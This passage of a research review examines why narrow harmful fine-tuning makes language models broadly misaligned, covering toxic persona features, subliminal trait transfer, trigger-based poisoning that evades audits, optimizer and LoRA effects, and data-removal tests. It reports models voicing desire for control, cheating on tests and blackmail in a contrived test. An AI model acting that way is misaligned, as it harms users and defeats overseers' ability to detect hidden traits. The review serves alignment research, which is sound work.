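Wang and colleagues called the most effective feature the toxic persona because it responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several other leading features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens these features because they make the harmful training answers more likely, and that misconduct spreads because the same features are associated with many other behaviors. A model could fit the same data by learning only to write bad code. Why training produces the broader change instead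 is a question about inductive bias, which the next section covers.

Other studies support parts of the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early stages of pretraining and found that adding them still shifted the behaviour of the finished assistant. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts in one field also did so in other fields.

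The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that harmful fine-tuning only removes the controls the developer added, so the model reverts towards the original text predictor. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. The insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often than a model trained to ignore its restrictions. Wang and colleagues also found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had fewer controls to lose.

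Two findings make it harder to argue that a single villain persona explains all the cases. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes a test on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction associated with insecure-code misalignment made that model more misaligned.

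Selection may also be only part of the explanation. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the assistant, although such stories offer no direct evidence about the assistant's own character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Tracing persona features to web documents

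If pretraining supplies the characters, attribution might identify the documents they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this on four open-weight models with about 8 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35 percent of its answers misaligned. They then looked for features that caused misalignment, much as Wang and colleagues had done. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature to a well-behaved version made 62 percent of its answers misaligned.

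They next ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the 23 selected features. For some features, the top documents were about villains, manipulation and domination, and included fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented harm as self-defence. Features related to sarcasm responded to mockery and cynical criticism on many subjects, and in some cases no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. Many of the top documents were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral questions. Much of this material isn't harmful in itself, and a filter for dangerous content would probably miss a good deal of it.

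To test whether such documents could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them:

| Training data | Highest misalignment | Incoherent answers in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Top documents, cleaned up and paired with a suitable question | 4.6% | 32% |
| New questions and answers that a language model wrote from the top documents | 10.8% | 5% |

With the first kind of data, either misalignment stayed very rare or many answers became incoherent. Raw documents were even less effective, although training on the top documents made the feature more active for 21 of the 23 features. The rewritten answers produced misalignment even when the documents came from a feature of a different model. Rewritten answers based on random documents had less effect. At the highest learning rate, they made 4.0 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 10.4 percent for those based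 on the top documents.

Both the content and the form of the top documents matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant rather than create a new one, and that answers written in an assistant's style do this efficiently. They could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the phrasing of machine-written text.

A more basic limit of the ranking is that a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it. To test whether it helped, researchers would have to remove or add such documents and repeat the pretraining. Vetter and colleagues also had to use documents from the data for Olmo 3 as a stand-in, because the developers of these models have not published their pretraining data.

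### Mixing in harmless data

Developers rarely train on harmful examples alone, so the effect of mixing in harmless data matters. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share with bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 percent was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero.

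Harmless data of a different kind can reduce misalignment even more on the usual questions but leave it common when the prompt asks for a different answer format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's. When a system prompt asked for the answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1 with only 20 percent insecure code, and 25.0 and 43.3 percent with 90 percent.

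The two studies may differ because models learn which conduct goes with which context. In Wang and colleagues' mixture, secure and insecure answers followed the same kinds of request, so the request didn't predict which kind of answer would follow. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixture, a request for code predicted misconduct and a conversation predicted good conduct. The studies also judged answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

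Dubiński and colleagues isolated the link better with a dataset of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20 percent of the dataset, GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

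If the link is the problem, more harmless data of the same kind should not help, but harmless data that break the link should. *ContextLift* (2026) reports this pattern. Adding generic safety examples reduced misalignment to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent, but one sentence that recalled the harmful training domain raised it again to 18.9 percent for security, 41.9 percent for law and 58.2 percent for medicine. Including the safety examples twice made no real difference. Placing a sentence that describes a situation before the request in the safety examples did help, and sentences from the harmful domain helped most.

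Researchers disagree about whether interleaving, or mixing benign examples into harmful fine-tuning data, prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at ICML in 2026, investigated the disagreement using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement came from the evaluation, because the standard questions are short and longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. No single property of the benign data explained the disagreement, but a region of the models' activations predicted which benign data would work, and rewriting the data to fall within that region greatly reduced misalignment.

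### When harmless data strengthen a harmful effect

Harmless examples can help instil a trait as well as confine it to a context. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which harmful examples have almost no effect until harmless ones are added. In a variant of the subliminal learning experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

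Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took still produced no German, and using twenty times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4 percent, so more training does not explain the result. Lists from other users alone also had no effect. If we treat each group of lists as one unit in the multilinear expansion, both single terms are therefore about zero and the pair term is about 72. The two groups are an almost pure example of the complementary pair described earlier.

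Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has one feature for the task, continuing lists, and another for the trigger, the name Michael. In the poisoned examples, the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The regression penalises large coefficients, which favours the task because it is assumed to be the larger feature. Later prompts mention Michael but contain no lists, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is then

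L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly the penalty holds back the task and trigger coefficients. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76 percent.

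We can use the formula to see what per-example scores would show. To a first approximation, the effect of removing one example is the slope of L with respect to its group's size:

| | Poisoned examples | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate effects of removing each one | 17 points | 0.9 points |
| Effect of removing the whole group | 76 points | 73 points |

The clean examples would look irrelevant to the trait, although it nearly disappears without them. A developer who audited the poisoned examples by training on them alone would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

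The effect extends to misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant that cheats on a stated test, all under an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, at most 6.7 percent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. They then replaced 80 percent of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 percent, though the model had seen only a fifth as many examples of cheating. Using mathematics problems instead of honest answers produced no such rise, and using general instructions produced a smaller one.

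Clean data are not always necessary. Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, which the regression does not predict. The experiments also included only two language models, both small. The outcome also depends on the optimizer. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain SGD instead of AdamW, it never answered Michael in German.

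## How inductive bias and the optimizer shape what the same data teach

In their last experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the optimizer, and the trait disappeared. No influence score can measure the effect of such a change, because attribution methods score only the data and treat the optimizer, the learning rate and the LoRA rank as fixed.

### One training example and two exact fits

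Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which here is proportional to its input. So the second weight always moves twice as far as the first, and training ends at (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. With small steps, both weights rise together until three times their shared value is 5, so training ends at (5/3, 5/3). Sign descent is an idealised form of Adam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* that Adam without its running averages of past gradients reduces to sign descent.

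| Input | Prediction after gradient descent | Prediction after sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training example | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Without the example, the weights would stay at zero and every prediction would be 0. The example's leave-one-out effect, measured as the drop in the prediction when the example is removed, therefore equals the prediction itself. For the input (2, 1), the effect is 4 under gradient descent and 5 under sign descent. For (1, −1), it is −1 under gradient descent and 0 under sign descent, so in the second case the example appears to have no influence. These scores are all correct, but they don't explain why the two models disagree.

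The example's effect depends on the optimizer, much as one document's effect can depend on another. Switching to sign descent adds 1 to the prediction for (2, 1) if the example is present and nothing if it is absent.

More data can remove the disagreement. If we add a second example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1, the only exact fit is (1, 2), and both optimizers reach it if their steps shrink over time. The optimizer affects the final solution here only when more than one solution fits the data exactly. We measure learned values on questions unlike the training data, where the data probably constrain the model's answers less than usual.

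### Optimizers and the kind of solution they find

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the same thing happens in neural networks. If a loss has a single minimum, the choice of optimizer affects only how quickly training gets there. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimizers can take different paths, especially early in training, and reach different minima. Training can reach only some of the functions that the architecture can represent, and the optimizer and the data determine which. Pascanu and colleagues think researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they find.

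Different optimizers correspond to different measures of the size of a parameter change, and each tends to find solutions that are small by its own measure. In the linear example, gradient descent found the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, and sign descent found the one with the smallest maximum absolute weight.

Pascanu and colleagues show that the choice of optimizer affects how much a network forgets. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. The networks started from identical weights, but those trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. It kept some accuracy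 on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, but with Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate. If this holds for language models, the optimizer partly determines how much of an early document's influence survives later training.

Their second case is an optimizer that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's current size, so small weights barely move. We can try the simplest version on the linear example, starting both weights at 0.001 because the optimizer never moves a weight that is exactly zero. Training ends near (0.05, 2.48), which fits the example as well as the other two solutions but predicts about 2.6 for the input (2, 1).

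These demonstrations use small networks, and Pascanu and colleagues compare them to thought experiments. They also concede that rewriting a model in terms of different parameters might achieve whatever a new optimizer can. This possibility blurs the line between optimizer and model, and LoRA, which changes what training can adjust, has some features of both.

### Why training prefers broad misalignment

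Emergent misalignment raises the same question about conduct. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might learn to give such advice but otherwise behave as before, or it might become malicious in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of model to find out why training tends to produce the generally malicious one.

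A model that gave bad advice only about medicine was hard to obtain. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its medical answers and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. With good advice from other fields mixed in, the model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice enough to eliminate general misalignment also reduced the rate of bad medical advice to below 5 percent.

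They therefore changed the training objective:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed misaligned only on medical questions but showed general misalignment when the researchers scaled up the parameters learned in fine-tuning. They based their comparison on models that passed this check.

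Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general solution in each of three forms: a single steering vector, a LoRA of rank 1 and a LoRA of rank 32. They compared each pair in two main ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change, even when they compared each solution at its own best size.
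- **Stability** is how well a solution withstands noise. The researchers replaced the learned parameters x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's.

When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow models, the models became generally misaligned. The general solution also affected predictions of pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same size did, which suggests that pretraining had already made general misalignment an important concept for the model.

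The general solution fits the medical data better, which is surprising because both models give bad medical advice. One possible explanation is that the narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and the loss heavily penalises rare failures. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 in 95 percent of cases, but 0.01 in the 5 percent where it misses the medical context. Its average probability is slightly higher than the general model's, at 0.52, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.80. However, language models recognise medical questions easily, which weakens this explanation.

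Another possibility is that the general solution is closer to how the data was produced. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under instructions to be subtly misaligned, and a short general instruction may be easier to learn than a conditional rule.

The result is strong evidence that one dataset can support two quite different characters. An ideal attribution method would show that the medical examples jointly have a large effect on general misalignment under ordinary training and almost none with the penalty. However, the two training methods also use different data, because the penalty requires extra questions on other subjects. Soligo and colleagues say that their metrics lack a strong theoretical grounding, that they have not tested whether the metrics predict how new models will generalise, and that they ran no pretraining experiments.

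The rank of the LoRA may matter as well. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks, around 50, although models with higher-rank LoRAs learned the coding task better. This would fit the idea that a limited number of parameters pushes a model towards a general solution. But only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, so the peak could easily be noise.

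Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that much of the apparent power of a few good examples to reverse misalignment almost immediately came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, whereas Soligo and colleagues found that vectors from differently trained misaligned models were very similar. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a solution that withstands random noise may not withstand further training on deliberately chosen data.

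### LoRA rank and subliminal learning

Subliminal learning gives a clearer view of how training settings matter. Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank while training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. They also tried replacing the name "Qwen" in the system prompt with "Claude", and the developer's name to match. The table gives the percentage of answers that named wolves, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model with its default prompt:

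| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Prompt naming Claude | 46.0 | 65.6 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 14.4 |

Both rows rise and then fall, a pattern that Nief and colleagues call an inverted U. The best rank was 8 for cats but 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

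The trait also depended on the prompt. A student trained at rank 32 with the Qwen prompt named wolves in only 12.9 percent of answers when tested without that prompt. Switching on the LoRA only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it on everywhere else recovered very little. The same number sequences could therefore teach a preference that applied only when a particular name was present.

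The left side of the inverted U is probably an artefact of using one learning rate for every rank. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a frozen weight matrix, where A and B are the trained matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. Under the scaling that Nief and colleagues used, low ranks need a larger learning rate than high ones. In later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 examples, models trained at low ranks acquired the trait when the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank. Models trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning did not acquire it at any learning rate tried.

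The right side depends on the amount of data. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every rank, and as the dataset grew towards a million, full fine-tuning came close to the same result. Repeating examples worked less well than adding new ones, since at high ranks forty passes through 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through about 26,000.

The trend reversed with a different kind of data. When students learned a love of owls from ordinary preference pairs chosen by Logit-Linear Selection, higher ranks produced more owls in their stories, so it is hard to give a general rule for how rank affects a trait. A developer who tested a dataset at only one rank and learning rate might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

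A similar problem affects comparisons between optimizers. Blank and colleagues found that in language models, only adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and not plain SGD, amplified the slight pull of a teacher's numbers towards the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer with plain SGD in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, even under full fine-tuning, but SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Some apparent differences between optimizers may therefore reflect how far training has progressed. Training progress cannot explain the difference in the linear example, where gradient descent does not reach the sign-descent solution at any learning rate.

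### Whether teacher and student must start alike

The starting weights are also part of the procedure. Hadley and Gultepe argue that teacher and student must share them for a trait to transfer. In their account, the teacher turns a trait into numbers almost as a random network would, which could also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) tested which weights the student and teacher must share in a small digit-recognition network. As in the digit experiment described earlier, the student copied only the teacher's extra outputs. Giving the student new random weights in its hidden layers weakened the transfer but did not prevent it, provided the network had enough extra outputs. Transfer even worked between two different architectures. But randomising the final layer, which converts the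 internal representation into digit scores, left the student doing no better than chance. The student therefore needs to read out its representation the way the teacher does, but it need not start with the same representation.

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They compared pairs of Pythia models that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. They made the same comparison with OLMo models of about a billion parameters, but varied the pretraining corpus instead of its order. They had to train their own Pythia models because the published ones that were supposed to have different starting weights did not.

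They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows this share and, for the students that passed, the median gain in percentage points over their matched controls:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
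| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer in the last row is weak but far more common than expected by chance. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither, 5,010 students beat every control, while a count above 586 would have been unusual if the teacher's trait had no effect. Number sequences can therefore transfer a trait without shared starting weights. Sharing them helped a great deal in Pythia, but in OLMo it gave no advantage over sharing neither.

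Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. In Pythia, the random sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from shuffled numbers. In OLMo, they preserved only 5 to 36 percent, so models may differ in how they carry the signal. The results come from small models without post-training, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged their general language ability.

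The student's stage of pretraining also mattered. Tang and colleagues used checkpoints from throughout pretraining as teachers and students, and found that the abilities to pass on and to acquire a trait developed separately. Number sequences from teachers based on the 85,000-step checkpoint of Pythia-160M affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself. Any score for those sequences would depend on which checkpoint learned from them.

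The starting weights may matter less when a trait is transferred through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City or Stalin transferred between model families through normal-looking text. But as with the selected preference data, the text may faintly express the sentiment, so this is weaker evidence about starting weights than transfer through numbers.

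### When different procedures give similar models

Two recent studies suggest that the procedure may matter less than these examples imply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained language models with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon, on the same data from the same starting weights, and compared the models' losses on new text.

They define relative generalization invariance as follows. For any two tokens d and d′, two models θ and θ′ satisfy

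L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

so that one model's loss differs from the other's by the same amount on every token. If one model has losses of 2.00 and 3.00 on two tokens, for example, the other might have 1.93 and 2.93. One model is then better overall, but both find the same tokens hard.

This held approximately for all six optimizers. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the Adam and Muon models on thousands of batches of text differed by a nearly constant 0.07. An agreement score, where 1 means a perfectly constant difference, exceeded 0.95 for every optimizer after about 2,000 steps. The pattern held across changes in the learning rate, the starting weights and parts of the architecture, and also appeared in models with 4.5 billion parameters. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one model on web text and another on academic papers or code, the score stayed below 0.95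 even with the same optimizer.

On this evidence, data largely determine what a model finds easy or hard, and the optimizer mostly determines how far it has progressed. This suggests that attribution scores computed under one optimizer may carry over to another, but the result may not extend to values. The agreement weakened on text less like the training data, and there was no clear sign of it on random tokens. Losses averaged over a batch can also hide large differences on a few unusual questions. The models' parameters and internal activity also grew less alike during training.

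The linear example shows how such agreement can coexist with different behaviour. The two solutions agree on (1, 2) and every multiple of it, but disagree on (2, 1). Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, Adam and Muon can satisfy the invariance exactly in a simple model, but their proof assumes training inputs spread evenly in all directions. Such inputs constrain predictions in every direction, so the disagreement in the linear example could not arise.

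In the second study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined emergent misalignment directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. The researchers wanted to know whether any schedule would produce a model that fitted the financial data equally well but was less misaligned on other subjects.

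They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. On 24 questions it was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but this was mostly noise. With 200 or more questions from two other sets, it was only 1.5 to 4.1 points. The largest difference among many pairs tends to exaggerate the real one, so these small values are fairly strong evidence that the choice of schedule made little difference. On 320 questions about harmful conduct, lower training loss was strongly correlated with more misalignment (0.75 to 0.84).

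This result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is hard to avoid. But the experiment covered only one model, one dataset and LoRA, and it varied the learning-rate schedule, which is a smaller change than adding a KL penalty for altered behaviour elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may never have reached meaningfully different solutions. The experiment shows that some changes of procedure have little effect on misalignment, while the KL penalty has a large effect.

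### From one model to a distribution of models

Even under a fixed procedure, an example's effect can differ from run to run. In the linear example, suppose the weights start at (0.2, 0.4) in half of all runs and at (−0.2, −0.4) in the other half. Gradient descent on the training example ends at (1, 2) either way, so the model predicts 4 for the input (2, 1). Without the example, the prediction stays at 0.8 or −0.8. The example's effect is therefore 3.2 in half of the runs and 4.8 in the other half, and averages 4.

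Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to treat training as drawing one model from a distribution, and to measure how removing an example changes that distribution. One measure is the change in the average, which most methods implicitly estimate. Others are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

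These measures can give different results. Suppose every run trained with a certain document produces a model that flatters in half its answers. Without the document, half of the runs produce a model that always flatters and the rest produce one that never does. The average flattery rate is 50 percent in both cases, so the document's average effect is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 50 percentage points. Besides the earlier regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found images of handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and retraining confirmed their predictions.

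A developer usually deploys only one of these models, and a score for that training run may not apply if the developer retrains it. The distribution is also specific to one training procedure, so a different optimizer or LoRA rank could change its average and spread.

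## What happens when the highest-ranked examples are removed

Removal tests check a ranking directly. Researchers delete the highest-ranked examples and retrain the model, then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen examples. They need the random comparison because training on less data can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples were deleted. The ranking passes only if deleting the highest-ranked examples has a larger effect than deleting random ones.

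A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The scores may have been inaccurate, or the influence may have been too diffuse, or the examples too redundant, for any small deletion to work. The model may also have shown the behaviour before the training stage whose data the researchers ranked.

### Seven behaviours of an Olmo 3 assistant

Rosser and Lee (2026) ran removal tests on ordinary tendencies of an assistant. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after midtraining and fine-tuned it with a LoRA of rank 64 on about 25,000 documents, a 1 percent sample of the data that its developers use to turn it into a reasoning assistant. They then picked seven behaviours on which the fine-tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

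- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 questions and had a language model score the answers. They also ranked all the documents for each behaviour, using four families of methods:

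- **Gradients.** The main method was EK-FAC, an approximation to the inverse Hessian that makes influence functions affordable for language models.
- **Activations.** These methods compare how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a document with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple linear classifier. Rosser and Lee trained one per behaviour to tell activations on answers that strongly show it from activations on answers that show the opposite, then applied it to the documents.
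- **An LLM judge.** Another language model read every document and scored it from −5 to 5.

The model was retrained without each method's top 10 percent of documents, and in a second round without its top 25 percent. For most behaviours, no method did clearly better than random removal. Refusal was the exception, and probes and the LLM judge worked best on it. A probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks was probably due to a fault in the fine-tuning, because that retrained model resembled the midtrained one on every other behaviour too.

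Removing the top 10 percent of documents did not change how often the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents, or roughly 50, pair the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2 percent contain the word "feeling". The removal deleted 2,500 documents, several times the number needed to include all of these.

For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also removed larger and larger shares of the data in the order given by the LLM judge. The behaviour declined, but it declined just as quickly when they removed documents at random.

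In another experiment, which did not select data by ranking, the researchers fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems or only on science and reasoning problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and both-sides framing, though coding problems have no obvious connection to either. Bold formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added to the coding data the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the increase in refusal returned.

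The second experiment removed every double asterisk, the code for bold type, from the training documents. The share of answers that used bold did not fall. Inaccurate influence scores cannot explain this, because choosing what to delete required no ranking.

### A control with a known source

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to delete. In the third column below, we calculated how much misalignment would remain if every financial document contributed equally and additively.

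| How the 6,000 documents were chosen | Financial documents left | Equal and additive prediction | Measured misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random removal halved the harmful data but lowered misalignment by only about a quarter, which suggests some redundancy. EK-FAC left fewer financial documents than the activation method, yet the resulting model was twice as misaligned. Each misalignment rate comes from 800 answers, so sampling error is only about one percentage point. Either the financial documents vary widely in their effect, or two training runs can differ by several points by chance.

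The control shows that the judge and the probe can work. But it was an easier test than the main one, because half of the data was harmful, all of it concerned one subject, and each method could delete half of the dataset instead of a tenth or a quarter. The judge's instructions may also have suited misalignment better than some of the seven behaviours. They listed indirect signs to look for, such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning, which have little to do with a behaviour like using bold type.

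### Why the behaviours survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through a weak influence spread across all the data. Or the midtrained model may already have had the behaviours as parts of one or more assistant personas. Fine-tuning would then only elicit a persona, and almost any assistant data could do that.

They found several signs of the second. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that the fine-tuning data partly come from. The midtrained model's answers often strayed from the question, so they compared it with the fine-tuned model again after starting its reasoning with "Okay," or after discarding unusable answers. These changes brought the midtrained model closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour, and on some the difference disappeared. A difference remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating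 feelings, the same three behaviours that coding data had produced only weakly or not at all.

The researchers also took answers from the published Olmo 3 assistant, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. Most behaviours appeared in the continuations, but refusing and validating feelings seemed to come from fine-tuning.

If a model had a behaviour before fine-tuning, a ranking of the fine-tuning documents cannot contain the behaviour's source, however accurate the scores are. This would explain most of the failures, but not the one for feelings, because fine-tuning apparently did teach that behaviour. Diffuse or redundant influence remains the better explanation for that failure.

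In a third experiment, Rosser and Lee tried to separate the two explanations by skipping midtraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained model for four times as long, which gave a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Removing documents now worked somewhat better, especially for feelings at 10 percent. However, models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so removal may have damaged the persona instead of the particular trait.

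The same problem affects the whole study. Only 49 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3, so a change in a behaviour may partly reflect how often the model acted as an assistant. With 100 questions per behaviour, the tests could also miss small effects. The difficulty extends beyond small replicas, as Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing undesirable examples from Gemini's fine-tuning data also works poorly in many cases. It examines negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

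### Removing bad advice from a dataset of bad advice

Rankings did better in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues worked with data they knew to be harmful. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong advice about careers, cars or education, then asked the resulting models 44 questions that tend to reveal emergent misalignment. They trained 12 models for each filtering condition, with different starting values and data orders.

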